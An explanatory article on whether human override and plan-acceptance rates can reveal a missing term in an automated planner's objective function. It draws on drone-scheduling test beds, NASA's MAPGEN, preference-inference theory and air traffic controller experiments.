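# Override and plan-acceptance rates as measures of objective misspecification

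## How planners score plans and how people refuse them

An automated planner is a computer program that works out a course of action, such as delivery routes, a factory's machine schedule, a Mars rover's work for the day, or flight paths for a group of drones. It starts from a description of the current state (where the vehicles are, how much fuel they carry, which jobs are waiting) and a set of constraints that every plan must satisfy, such as the range of each vehicle. Many plans usually satisfy the constraints, so the planner chooses among them with an objective function, a formula that gives each plan a single score. It searches through candidate plans and proposes the one with the highest score.

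In many systems a person then decides whether the plan goes ahead. Rejecting the plan, changing it or doing the job by hand all count as overrides. The override rate is the share of proposed plans that people override, and the acceptance rate is the share that go ahead unchanged. Both rates are easy to collect, but they are imperfect measures of whether the objective function is wrong. People who keep refusing the plans that score best may care about something the function leaves out, but they may also be acting out of habit, distrust or haste, or on information that the planner lacks.

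### A missing term in a weighted sum

A common form of objective function is the weighted sum. For a plan *p*,

S(p) = w₁f₁(p) + w₂f₂(p) + … + wₙfₙ(p)

Each *f* measures one feature of the plan, such as the number of tasks it completes, and each weight *w* sets how many points a unit of that feature is worth. Objective misspecification is a difference between this coded formula and what the people the planner serves want. A weight may be wrong, or the formula may be missing a term for something that matters to people.

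In an invented example, a planner for a group of drones gives a plan 10 points for each unit of task priority and subtracts 2 points for each minute the drones spend flying between tasks. The drones are following plan B when the planner finds plan A.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Units of task priority (10 points each) | 10 | 9 |
| Minutes between tasks (−2 points each) | 4 | 5 |
| **Planner's score** | **92** | **80** |
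| Minutes within range of enemy fire (not in the formula) | 6 | 1 |
| **Score if each of those minutes costs 3 points** | **74** | **77** |

The planner proposes A, which scores 15% better. An operator who penalizes each minute of exposure to enemy fire by 3 points prefers B and refuses A. Because plan A is also better on both features in the formula, no positive weights on those features would rank B first, and the formula would need a new term to do so.

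Whether an operator overrides a plan also depends on how much the omitted term matters to them. Plan A scores 12 points higher than plan B but involves five more minutes of exposure, so an operator will prefer B only if they would deduct more than 2.4 points per minute of exposure. An operator who would deduct 2 points accepts plan A, even though the planner's score omits exposure.

### One operator and four vehicles

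A research test bed called OPS-USERS (Onboard Planning System for Unmanned Vehicles Supporting Expeditionary Reconnaissance and Surveillance) has working versions of all these parts. *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* (Clare, Cummings and colleagues, 2012) describes a simulated command centre in which one operator supervises four vehicles: a fixed-wing drone, a rotary-wing drone, an unmanned boat and an armed drone. The vehicles search an area for moving targets and track any they find, and the armed drone destroys hostile targets once the operator approves the launch.

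The operator decides which tasks belong in the plan but does not steer the vehicles, which divide the tasks among themselves by a kind of auction. Each vehicle bids on a task according to how much the task would raise the score of its own plan, and the highest bidder takes it. For four vehicles and ten tasks, this takes less than a second, according to Cummings, How and colleagues in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*. The original objective function rewarded the number of tasks assigned, weighted by priority, and penalised switching times between vehicles.

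When the planner finds a schedule that scores at least 5% better than the current one, a button flashes green and an alert sounds. (The version that Cummings and her co-authors used had a threshold of 10%.) The button opens a screen that compares the current schedule with the proposed one. The operator can accept the proposal, cancel and keep the current schedule, or modify the proposal by dragging an unassigned task into it. The planner then tries to compute a new schedule that includes the task. If time, fuel or a more important task prevents this, the task becomes unassigned again.

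In *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (2010), Clare treats such an edit as an added constraint. The planner fills in the rest of the schedule using the same formula as before. An operator who wants something the formula does not emphasise may therefore need many rounds of editing to reach an acceptable plan.

The designers call a planner of this kind "brittle", meaning that it can consider only quantifiable variables judged critical at the design stage, with weights fixed in advance. If new orders put close tracking ahead of wide search, a different plan becomes best, but the formula still ranks plans as before. After an earlier experiment with the test bed, about 35% of participants expressed frustration with the planner, and one wrote that it "doesn't have same priorities I do".

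More careful design would help only up to a point. In a paper for the 2005 *Workshop on Mixed-Initiative Planning and Scheduling*, Kirkpatrick, Dilkina and Havens give several reasons why a feature may be missing from a planner's model. It may be so specialised that the modellers forget it until they see a "solution" that violates it. The modelling language may be unable to express it. Or it may have too many variants to write down in practice. The developers of a scheduler for the US Air Force's satellite network, whose work Clare and colleagues review, add that people probably evaluate plans in a non-linear way, which a fixed formula captures poorly. The first reason is the most encouraging for anyone who studies overrides, because the modellers discover the missing term when they see a plan fail.

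### Six participants who weighed more than the instructions

Clare and colleagues describe an experiment by Forest and colleagues in which people chose by their own criteria. Six participants prepared missions for several drones with the help of a planning algorithm. Each target had a known value and risk. The planner scored plans on five factors: total target value, risk, the share of available missiles used, distance and mission time. Some versions of the interface had sliders for changing the weights on these factors. The instructions encouraged participants to maximise target value and minimise mission time.

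The plans that scored best on value and time, the two criteria in the participants' instructions, came from an interface without sliders. Plans scored worse on these criteria when participants could change the weights, yet participants gave their highest rating to the interface with the most control over the objective. The experimenters concluded that people had probably also considered other criteria, such as risk or distance. In discussions afterwards, participants confirmed that they had set their own tolerance for risk and considered more than time and value.

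Risk was already in the planner's formula, but it was not in the two criteria the experimenters used to compare the plans. From the scores alone, they could reasonably have concluded that sliders make people plan badly. The evidence for a difference in aims comes from the interviews, and people who explain a choice afterwards sometimes give a reason that played little part at the time. There were also only six participants, and they had up to 15 minutes to plan a mission whose targets did not change. The experiment makes it plausible that people bring their own objective to a planner, but it does not establish how often they do so.

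### Rejection, edit, takeover and silence

How much an analyst can learn from a refusal depends on the form it takes.

A rejection is a bare no. In OPS-USERS it means that the operator kept the current schedule C when the planner offered a proposal P. Suppose that the operator scores plans exactly as the planner does, except for one missing feature *g* with a positive weight *v*. The planner offers P only if its score is at least 5% higher, so a rejection implies

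v × [g(C) − g(P)] > S(P) − S(C) ≥ 0.05 × S(C)

If the current schedule is worth 80 points, the missing consideration must have been worth more than 4 points in that choice. This sets a minimum for its size but doesn't identify it. The inequality fails if the operator never looked at the proposal, disagrees with the other weights or pressed the wrong button.

Edits are more informative because they show how the operator wanted the plan to change, for example by adding a search of the north-east corner. The planner can also score the edited schedule, and any drop in the score roughly measures how much the operator was willing to give up for the change. In OPS-USERS, however, the planner rearranges the other tasks after every edit, so the final schedule is only partly the operator's work. If an added task drops back out, the final schedule doesn't show the attempt, even though it is just as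 good a sign of what the operator wanted. An analyst therefore needs the attempted edits as well as the successful ones.

In a takeover, the person stops using the plan and does the job directly, as when a driver takes the wheel of an automated car. OPS-USERS does not let people do this for individual vehicles. The nearest equivalent is to create a new search task on the map, which forces the vehicles to reallocate their work. A takeover can leave the fullest record of all, because it can show everything the person did instead. But skill and time limit what people can do by hand, so what they did may differ from what they would have liked to do. The record also does not show which part of the original plan they objected to.

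People sometimes ignore a planner's proposals without explicitly refusing them. Some participants in the OPS-USERS experiment on replanning prompts essentially ignored the automation. For NASA's Mars Exploration Rovers, which landed in January 2004, ground staff built each day's activity plan with a system called MAPGEN, which could plan everything automatically with one command. Bresina, Jónsson, Morris and Rajan report, in the volume edited by Ferguson and colleagues, that this command produced nearly optimal plans by the number of science observations, but staff rarely used it. The plans were often worse on preferences and other quality criteria that nobody had encoded. They also lacked an intuitive structure, which made them hard to explain at the meeting where scientists and mission specialists approved the plan.

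Staff mostly added selected observations a few at a time instead. A log of rejected plans would have shown very little, because people seldom asked for plans they would have disliked. So a planner with a serious omission can have a low override rate. However, the MAPGEN case does not isolate the effect of the omission, because the plans were also hard to explain, and that would have discouraged staff even if the objective had been complete.

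### Other faults that produce the same refusal

A person may refuse a plan for a good reason other than a missing term in the planner's objective. The planner maximises a weighted sum, within constraints, using predictions from a model of the world, and an error in any of these can make it rank the wrong plan first.

First, a wrong weight can lead an operator to refuse a plan. In a version of the earlier example that leaves out exposure to enemy fire, plan A needs 7 minutes between tasks instead of 4. The planner still proposes plan A, which scores 86 against 80 for plan B. An operator who thinks each minute should subtract 6 points scores A at 58 and B at 60, and refuses A. The formula already includes every consideration that matters to this operator, so adding a term would be the wrong repair, although a new term that happened to track flying time might appear to work.

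Wrong constraints are harder to tell from missing terms, because designers sometimes use a constraint to stand in for a preference. MAPGEN's users could require that three atmospheric images be at least thirty minutes and at most six hours apart, but they could not express their preference for the widest possible spacing. Under that rule, a gap of thirty-one minutes was as good as one of three hours. A scientist who moved the images further apart would have been supplying a term missing from the objective. If the scientist had asked for a gap of twenty-five minutes, the limit itself would more likely have been wrong.

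A planner can also have the right objective but an inaccurate model of the situation. The target model in OPS-USERS assumes that targets do not react to the vehicles, and it uses an expected speed that a mission planner estimates beforehand. The system does not handle uncertainty about the vehicles' health or whether they will complete their tasks. An operator who believes that a boat is evading the search or a drone is about to fail may refuse a schedule while agreeing with every weight in the objective.

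A planner with a correct model can still search poorly. When an OPS-USERS vehicle has time to spare, it looks only four waypoints ahead because the computation grows exponentially with the length of the path. Cummings and colleagues expect operators to correct this short-sightedness by creating search tasks in remote areas. An analyst who found many such tasks in the log might infer that the objective undervalues remote areas, when the planner had never examined a path that reached them.

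A log might record that an operator cancelled a schedule that the planner had scored 8% better than the current one. The operator may have cared about exposure to enemy fire, wanted to give flying time more weight than the designers did, or suspected that a target had changed course. The operator may also have been too busy to look at the schedule. The override alone doesn't show whether the objective is missing a term.

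## Why the override rate alone cannot show a missing term

The override rate depends partly on how many proposals people read, how much they trust the planner and how hard it is to intervene. Using a log of a thousand proposals instead of a single cancelled schedule should average out isolated slips, but not these influences. A small model with invented numbers shows how each one changes the rate.

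### A model of one decision

Suppose that an operator reads a proposal and considers keeping the current plan instead. Refusing brings a gain *G* on the missing term, such as less exposure to enemy fire. It also brings a loss *L* on the coded terms, which is the number of points by which the proposal outscores the current plan. Intervening takes some effort, *c*. If all three are in the planner's points, the operator should override when G is greater than L + c. People are not perfectly consistent, so the model adds noise, and the chance of an override becomes

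P(override) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(G − L − c)))

This is the logistic curve, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and passes 0.5 where G equals L + c. *k* sets how closely the operator's choices follow the balance of points. At k = 0 the operator chooses at random, with both options equally likely.

In the drone example, refusing plan A avoids five minutes of exposure and gives up 12 points. For an operator who would deduct 3 points per minute of exposure, G is 15. With c = 1 and k = 0.75, the balance is 2 points in favour of refusing, and the chance of an override is 82%. If a proposal beats the current plan by only 4 points and leaves exposure unchanged, the balance is −5 and the chance is about 2%. If a clumsier screen raised c, the effort of overriding, from 1 point to 5, the operator would refuse plan A only 18% of the time, even though their dislike of enemy fire had not changed.

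*MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) proposes a similar model for people who supervise robots. A person tends to take over when they value their own choice of action above the action they expect from the robot by more than a margin c, which represents effort. The model uses a curve from the normal distribution instead of a logistic curve, but the two have nearly the same shape. In their simulations, Korkmaz and Bıyık tuned c to keep the share of interventions below 30%. An experimenter can therefore set the override rate without changing what the simulated people want.

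Both models assume that people judge one action or plan at a time, which may be wrong for takeovers. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) had eight people supervise a simulated robot on three object-handling tasks. Relative to the best available action, the robot's actions were about as good when people took over as when they did not. People tended to take over after a stretch of stalled or reversed progress.

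How long people wait before intervening also depends on experience. In interviews for *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices relied on clear signs, such as the robot having stopped, while experts gave the robot more time and stepped in only when they detected inefficiency or failure. Accepting or rejecting a complete plan is a more self-contained decision, so the simple model probably suits it better. But an operator may cancel today's schedule because of the last five schedules, in which case nothing in today's schedule will explain the cancellation.

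### Three ways to reach 10%

To get from single decisions to an override rate, the model needs to allow for proposals that nobody reads. Let *a* be the examination rate, the share of proposals that people actually evaluate. Let *m* be the share in which the missing term matters. People override a fraction *h* of the proposals they examine when the term matters and a fraction *f* when it does not. They also reject a fraction *b* of the proposals they have not examined, by reflex. The override rate is then

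r = a[mh + (1 − m)f] + (1 − a)b

Here h and f are the logistic probabilities averaged over many proposals. Even with a perfect objective, f would stay above zero, because people sometimes reject plans that match their own earlier judgement.

With b = 0, three invented teams of users all override 10% of proposals:

| | Attentive team, small gap | Distrustful team, no gap | Inattentive team, large gap |
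|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals examined (a) | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| Proposals where the missing term matters (m) | 10% | 0% | 50% |
| Overrides when it matters (h) | 82% | none to count | 90% |
| Overrides when it does not (f) | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| **Override rate (r)** | **10%** | **10%** | **10%** |

The attentive team's override rate is 0.10 × 0.82 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.10. The distrustful team refuses a tenth of all proposals, although the objective leaves out nothing the team cares about. The inattentive team would refuse half of the proposals if it examined them all, but it examines only a fifth, so its override rate is 0.2 × (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.10.

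The right repair depends on the team. Out of 1,000 proposals, the attentive team accepts 18 in which the missing term matters, and the inattentive team accepts 410. Adding the term would help the inattentive team most and do nothing for the distrustful one. But an engineer who sees only the 10% override rate has no reason to treat the teams differently.

Changes in the rate are also hard to interpret. If the inattentive team started examining 40% of proposals, its override rate would double to 20% with no change in the objective. An engineer might conclude that the planner had got worse, when the team was only noticing more of its existing faults.

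### Splitting the rate by the candidate term

An analyst who suspects that a particular term is missing can do better by dividing the log into two groups: proposals to which the term applies, such as those that add exposure to enemy fire, and all the others. To do this, the analyst must be able to calculate exposure for every plan, including the rejected ones. With b = 0, the override rate is a × h in the first group and a × f in the second.

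| | Candidate term at stake | Not at stake | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive team | 82% | 2% | 41 |
| Distrustful team | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| Inattentive team | 18% | 2% | 9 |

Proposals can differ in exposure even if the distrustful team does not care about it, so that team has entries in both columns. Its two rates are equal, as expected if the candidate term played no part in its decisions.

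The ratio is useful because attention cancels out of it when people examine both kinds of proposal equally often: (a × h) / (a × f) = h / f. The inattentive team's ratio would be 9 whether it examined 5% of proposals or all of them.

The split still does not show how strongly people feel about the term. Rates of 18% and 2% could come from a team that examines a fifth of its proposals and refuses 90% of the examined ones that add exposure, or from a team that examines every proposal and refuses 18% of those that add exposure. Neither the examination rate nor h, the refusal rate among examined proposals that add exposure, can exceed 100%, so both must be at least 18%.

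Attention no longer cancels out of the ratio if operators examine proposals that affect the candidate term more or less often than others. For example, a red warning on the map might lead them to examine 90% of the proposals that add exposure and 30% of the others. If they refuse 10% of the proposals they examine in each group, the override rates are 9% and 3%, and the ratio of 3 wrongly suggests a missing term. The opposite error occurs if exposure mostly arises in the middle of a fight, when operators have no time to open the comparison screen. If they examine 10% of the proposals that add exposure and refuse 90% of those (h), but examine 90% of the others and refuse 10% of those (f), both override rates are 9% and don't reveal a serious omission.

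Reflex rejections also prevent the cancellation, because they add the same amount to both groups' override rates. If the inattentive team rejects a tenth of the proposals it has not examined, its rates become 26% and 10%, and the ratio falls from 9 to 2.6.

Proposals that add exposure may also differ from the others in how much they gain on the coded terms. Operators with k = 0.75 and c = 1 who do not mind exposure refuse about 2.3% of proposals that gain 4 points and 0.12% of those that gain 8. If the proposals that add exposure gain 4 points and the others gain 8, these operators will refuse the ones that add exposure about twenty times as often. The analyst should therefore compare proposals with similar score gains, or include the gain in the statistical model.

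### What behaviour alone leaves open

All these calculations assume that people override more often when they have more to gain. No record of behaviour can establish this assumption, however obvious it seems. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general limit on what anyone can learn about people's preferences from their behaviour.

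Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by two hidden parts. A reward function R gives the value of each action in each situation, and so represents what the person wants. A decision procedure p turns these wants into behaviour, and contains all the person's habits, biases and mistakes. (They call p a "planner", but it is part of the person, not planning software.) An observer sees the resulting behaviour, π = p(R), and tries to work out R.

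Their first theorem states that for any behaviour and any reward function, some decision procedure produces that behaviour when given that reward function. The one-line proof uses a procedure that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward function is. More data would not help, because the theorem already assumes the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

Consider an operator who refuses every plan that adds exposure to enemy fire. Each of these explanations fits the log exactly:

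- The operator dislikes exposure and chooses sensibly.
- The operator has no preferences and refuses such plans by a fixed rule.
- The operator values the act of refusing such plans for its own sake.
- The operator likes exposure and always picks the option they like less.

An engineer who believed the last explanation would give the planner a bonus for flying through enemy fire. Such errors could be serious. Using a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any policy a machine follows, there is some reward function under which it would lose at least half as much as the worst possible policy could. Watching the person cannot rule out that reward function, because every reward function is compatible with the person's behaviour.

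Preferring the simplest explanation of the log gives little reason to reject the stranger ones, though most people would dismiss them as contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. A program that describes the behaviour needs only a line or two more to add "and the person wants nothing", so in any reasonable programming language the strange explanations are almost as short as the shortest one.

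It does not follow that the sensible explanation is much longer, and Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that it is. They argue that human biases take a lot of detail to specify, that people disagree about what is rational, and that centuries of work have produced no simple recipe for separating wants from mistakes. These arguments show that the sensible explanation is complicated, but human behaviour is complicated too, and the sensible explanation may still be the shortest way to generate it. A similar argument would cast doubt on physics, since one can always replace the laws and starting conditions with a list of everything that happened.

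The reversed explanation is harder to dismiss, because it does not depend on the conjecture. Negating both p and R in a sensible pair gives the same behaviour and lengthens the description by at most two minus signs, so simplicity can favour the original pair only slightly.

Armstrong and Mindermann also give an example in which two exactly opposite reward functions lead to the same choice without any irrationality. Alice holds a full house at poker, and only four tens would beat her. Bob has been betting confidently, and she calls. She may want the money and think he is unlikely to have four tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has them.

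In practice, an observer would watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards, but can learn from this only by assuming that she then acts in her own interest. Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises "normative assumptions", because they concern what counts as reasonable behaviour and do not come from observation. The override model's requirement that k be positive is one such assumption. It excludes an operator who likes exposure but always chooses against it. Few engineers would object to the assumption, but the log contains no evidence for it.

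### What assumptions buy

Once the analyst accepts that assumption and a few others, override rates can reveal a good deal, including the size of the missing weight. The planner's own score makes this possible, because it gives the analyst a ruler. Write *v* for the points an operator would deduct per minute of exposure. The logistic model then becomes

ln[P / (1 − P)] = k × (v × minutes avoided − L − c)

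The left side is the log-odds of an override, and the analyst can calculate it from the override rate for each kind of proposal. Suppose that the log contains many proposals of three kinds:

| Points lost by refusing (L) | Minutes of exposure avoided | Override rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 2.3% | −3.75 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.12% | −6.75 |
| 12 | 5 | 82% | 1.5 |

The proposals in the top two rows differ only in points. Four extra points lower the log-odds by 3, so k is 0.75 per point. Putting this into the top row gives c = 1. The bottom row then requires 1.5 = 0.75 × (5v − 13), so v = 3, the weight the example began with. (A rate of 0.12% would take thousands of proposals to measure. A real analysis would fit the curve to many kinds of proposal at once.)

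The calculation requires the coded weights to be correct, because it measures the other quantities against them. It also assumes that every proposal has the same k and the same c, and that operators examine every proposal. If they examine only a fifth and accept the rest unexamined, the three rates fall to about 0.46%, 0.023% and 16%. An analyst who still assumes full attention will then calculate an exposure weight of 2.6 points instead of 3, and an effort of 3.2 points instead of 1. The analyst therefore mistakes inattention for reluctance to intervene and underestimates the missing term.

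Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models how people choose between two options. The log-odds of a choice equal a default tendency plus attention multiplied by the difference in value. If attention and defaults can vary freely from one pair to the next, any set of values will fit the choices. A near-even split may mean that the two options are about equally good, or that one is much better in a way that few people notice. Similarly, an operator who barely notices exposure on a crowded screen can produce the same override log as one who sees it but cares little about it.

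Pooling such choices can even put options in the wrong order. Xing gives an example with three options whose true values are 2, 1 and 0. In every pair, most people choose the better option. But the difference between the lower two is much easier to see, so people choose more consistently between them. A standard model that assigns one score to each option then ranks the middle one first. More data would not correct the ranking, because the model treats an easy comparison as a large difference in value.

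People also differ in how sharply they respond to the same difference. Xing reanalysed 31,854 choices by 25 people who judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so they knew the correct answers. The quantity corresponding to k ranged from 0.45 to 2.70, a factor of six. Judging angles is different from judging plans, but operators are probably no more alike when the plans are complicated and the right answer is a matter of opinion.

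A wrong assumption about how people decide can be worse than an imprecise one. Steinhardt and Evans simulated the inference for a woman who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. One model assumed that she chooses the best action apart from random noise. After six days of delay, it assigned a high probability to her not caring about the task. A model that allowed for procrastination never did. An operator who leaves a bad plan in place until the last minute could mislead an analyst in the same way.

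A model can predict behavior accurately and still be wrong about what people want. Steinhardt and Evans describe a person who does boring work for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100. A model that assumes the person enjoys boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly. Override logs have the same weakness because most entries are acceptances. For each of the three teams above, a model that always predicts acceptance is right 90% of the time, even though it contains no information about what anyone wants.

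### What extra data buy

Some of these assumptions can be replaced with measurements, most easily the one about attention. In OPS-USERS, the software could log each time an operator opens the comparison screen. If opening the screen meant examining the proposal, the log would show that the inattentive team opened 20% of proposals and refused half of those, while the attentive and distrustful teams opened all of them and refused a tenth. But an operator can open the screen without thinking about the proposal, so the count gives only an upper limit on a.

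Response times can help separate close calls from clear ones. In the data on angles, people took an average of 2.2 seconds when the two bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. From the choice alone, Xing could learn which bar was better but almost nothing about how much better it was. A quick refusal may therefore reflect a stronger objection than a slow one, though a quick answer can also come from someone who has not looked.

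To measure f, an analyst needs cases where the right answer is known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) responds to Armstrong and Mindermann's result by proposing to collect behaviour on tasks whose rewards are known and use it to learn how people's wants turn into actions. For a planner, this could mean a training exercise in which operators earn money according to the coded score and nothing else. The objective would then have no missing term, so refusals must have some other cause. If the distrustful team still refused 10% of proposals in the exercise, the analyst would have little reason to look for a missing term. The method assumes that people behave in the exercise as they do at work, which is doubtful if the exercise lacks the danger and time pressure of the real job.

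According to *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), choices between pairs cannot determine the level or scale of people's values, but ratings against two fixed thresholds can if the values follow a normal distribution. Suppose that 84% of operators rate a plan above 50 on an agreed scale and 50% rate it above 80. The mean is then 80 and the standard deviation 30, because 84% of a normal distribution lies above the point one standard deviation below its mean. A wide spread would indicate that operators disagree about the plan and that one new term with one weight will not satisfy them all. But this method replaces an assumption about choices with the assumption that everyone understands "50" and "80" in the same way.

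Experiments reveal more because they change the situation and record how people respond. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from choices over time. Different reward functions can explain the same choices perfectly and still predict different choices in a new environment, so changing the environment can separate them. To test a planner, an experimenter could use a simulator to add exposure to a random half of the proposals without changing anything else about them. Score gains would then be the same in both halves, on average, so they could not explain a difference in override rates. Attention could still explain it if the added exposure made people look harder.

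Even this kind of test cannot detect some errors. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) study a simulated user who repeatedly chooses among options and learns from each success or failure. Suppose the user mistakes half of all successes for failures. An option that works 80% of the time then seems to work 40% of the time, and the user makes the same choices as an unbiased person whose options really are that poor. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer who sees only the choices can do no better than guess which kind of user they are watching. Similarly, an operator who overlooks half of a planner's successes could leave the same log as a fair-minded operator with a worse planner.

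Biechy and colleagues then let the observer intervene by making an option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user stops choosing it. A user with confirmation bias, who explains away results that contradict their expectations, keeps choosing it, so the observer can detect the bias. But the test does not work on a user who mistakes successes for failures, because that user sees every real failure correctly and stops choosing the option, as an unbiased user would.

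## How often people reject plans that match their own judgement

The invented teams in the previous section refused 2% or 10% of the proposals they examined even when no missing term affected them. Real people can refuse far more. One way to measure this is to show people their own earlier plans as if a planner had produced them. The share they refuse is their baseline rejection rate, which is roughly the override rate to expect from a planner with the right objective.

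### Controllers who refused their own solutions

The European project MUFASA (Multidimensional Framework for Advanced SESAR Automation) ran such a test with 16 air traffic controllers from Shannon, Ireland. Twelve were en-route controllers, who handle aircraft between airports, three were finishing their en-route training, and one worked in a control tower. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes the procedure.

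In the first week, the controllers solved conflicts by hand in a simulator. Each run lasted two minutes and contained one pair of aircraft on course to pass too close together, hidden among other traffic. Controllers could change an aircraft's heading or speed but not its altitude. The researchers showed four traffic situations four times each, rotating the map and renaming the entry and exit points so that the repeats looked new.

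They then turned the recorded solutions into advice. In the fourth week, the controllers saw the same traffic again, with an on-screen message proposing a way to resolve the conflict. They believed the advice came from an automated system, but half of it replayed the controller's own solution. The other half came from a colleague who had also solved the conflict safely, but had moved a different aircraft or used a different type or direction of manoeuvre. Controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject the advice, and could solve the conflict their own way if they rejected it. In interviews afterwards, they said they had not recognised the replays as their own work.

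The controllers rejected 61 of 256 replays, or 23.8%, according to TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, the web page of the follow-up project. Westin counts 64, or 25%, which fits the other figures in his thesis:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Controller's own solution | 75.0% | 25.0% |
| Colleague's different solution | 56.6% | 43.4% |
| All advice, busy traffic | 74.6% | 25.4% |
| All advice, light traffic | 57.0% | 43.0% |

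Controllers refused 43% of the proposals that came from a colleague at the same centre, and they refused their own solutions at more than half that rate. An engineer who saw controllers refuse 43% of a planner's proposals would probably suspect a serious fault in its objective. The instructions may have raised both rates. The researchers told controllers that the advice would always solve the conflict, though not necessarily in the best way, and encouraged them to look for solutions they preferred.

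Traffic made as much difference as the origin of the advice. Westin suggests that controllers in busy traffic did not fully evaluate what they accepted. Their agreement ratings give this some support. In light traffic they rated their own solutions 0.61 standard deviations above their colleagues', and in busy traffic the gap was 0.33, but this change was not statistically significant (p = 0.095).

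The 256 decisions about replays came from only 16 people, so they may not be independent, and one stubborn controller could account for many of the refusals. Treating the decisions as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 29% around the 23.8% rejection rate. The usual correction divides the number of decisions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of decisions per person and ρ measures how alike one person's decisions are, from 0 to 1. Dividing the 256 decisions among 16 controllers gives m = 16, although Westin's description of the procedure mentions only eight replays each. He does not report ρ. If it were 0.1, the 256 decisions would be equivalent to about 100 independent ones, and the interval would widen to 16–32%. At 0.2 it would be 13–34%. These intervals apply only to controllers like the ones at Shannon, working under similar conditions.

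### Why people turn down their own plans

Controllers may solve the same conflict differently on different days, so a solution from the first week may not be the one they would choose in the fourth. They may dislike advice, from people as well as machines. Or the display may fail to show them why a solution works, or may draw their attention to a better one. Westin, Borst and Hilburn tested each explanation in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, with five experienced Swedish controllers and nine in training.

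To measure consistency, they had all 14 controllers solve the same disguised conflict four times. In at least three of the four repeats, seven controllers steered the aircraft they moved first behind the other one, and four steered it in front. The remaining three did each twice. But only three controllers turned the same aircraft to the right in at least three repeats. Westin's later analysis, which includes the Irish controllers, also found that controllers were consistent in their broad approach but not in details such as the direction and size of a turn. A replay reproduces all of these details, including those the controller might choose differently next time.

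Asking people what they prefer also doesn't reliably show how they would solve a problem themselves. Seven of the Swedish controllers consistently solved the conflict by having aircraft A pass behind aircraft B. When the researchers asked how they would prefer to solve it, none chose that arrangement and four chose the opposite one.

Inconsistency alone could explain the Irish results. Suppose that each conflict has two workable solutions and that a controller chooses their usual one 76% of the time. The controller accepts all advice that matches the choice they would make today and rejects 68% of the rest. A replay differs from today's choice 2 × 0.76 × 0.24 = 36% of the time, so the controller rejects 25% of replays. The colleague's solution is always the other one, so it differs from today's choice 64% of the time, and the controller rejects it 43% of the time. Both rejection rates match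 the experiment, although this model assumes no bias against automation. But a perfectly consistent controller who refused a quarter of matching advice out of distrust could also produce them.

To test for distrust, Westin and his co-authors told the five experienced controllers that some of the advice came from another controller and some from automation. The controllers accepted 19 of 20 pieces of advice, so there was almost no variation to explain. The only one they rejected was a controller's own solution, labelled as automated. In questionnaires, the controllers slightly preferred the human adviser and thought its solutions were more like their own, even though the two sources offered the same kinds of solution.

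Two of the controllers also admitted to accepting advice that they disagreed with. A low baseline rejection rate can therefore mean that people accept advice whether or not they agree with it. Timing may have contributed to this acceptance. The researchers showed the advice 20 seconds into the run so that it would arrive before the controllers had made up their minds. On their own, these controllers had waited 53 seconds on average before acting.

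The nine trainees used two versions of the display, one of which showed more clearly which aircraft was causing a conflict. They said this version made the advice easier to understand, but they accepted no more of it. Across both versions, they accepted 14 of 18 solutions based on their own work and 12 of 18 based on a colleague's. Their baseline rejection rate, for solutions based on their own work, was 22%. This is close to the Irish figure, but with only 18 decisions the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 45%. The clearer version also led them to change aircraft speeds more often, so a solution recorded on one display may not represent what a person would do on another.

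Westin and colleagues conclude that inconsistency could have caused the refusals at Shannon, and that their evidence is too weak to attribute them to the source or the display. They also acknowledge that the original experiment may have defined a controller's "own" solution badly. If a controller cares most about which aircraft passes behind, a replay can match their solution in other respects and still be wrong.

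### Personal advice that people edited

A later project, MAHALO (Modern ATM via Human / Automation Learning Optimisation), compared several kinds of advice in Italy and Sweden. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) report 36 controllers in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*. In a fuller account, *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues report 34 and analyse 32, because the data from two were faulty.

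Each controller first solved six conflicts six times each. Four to six weeks later, they received advice on two of these conflicts. Personalised advice followed the pattern of the controller's own solutions, and group advice came from a model trained on many controllers' solutions. Optimised advice ignored their preferences and aimed to keep aircraft apart while deviating as little as possible from the flight path. Controllers could accept the advice, nudge the heading by a few degrees or make larger changes. Those in Sweden could also reject it outright.

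In Sweden, controllers generally accepted personalised advice as given. In one of the two Italian conflicts, they generally accepted the optimised advice and made small changes to the other two kinds. The distance they finally left between the aircraft differed from the personalised advice by an average of 1.62 nautical miles, and from the optimised advice by 0.54. Such changes count as overrides, so a baseline that includes them can be higher than MUFASA's, which counted only rejections.

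Part of the explanation is that six solutions were too few to establish what a controller preferred. Most controllers had varied which aircraft they moved, which way they turned it and how much distance they left. The optimised advice also differed between countries. In Italy it appeared early, with a target separation of about 7 nautical miles; in Sweden it appeared more than a minute later, with a target of about 10.5. The designers had given the model different options to choose from at the two sites, so "optimised" meant different things in each.

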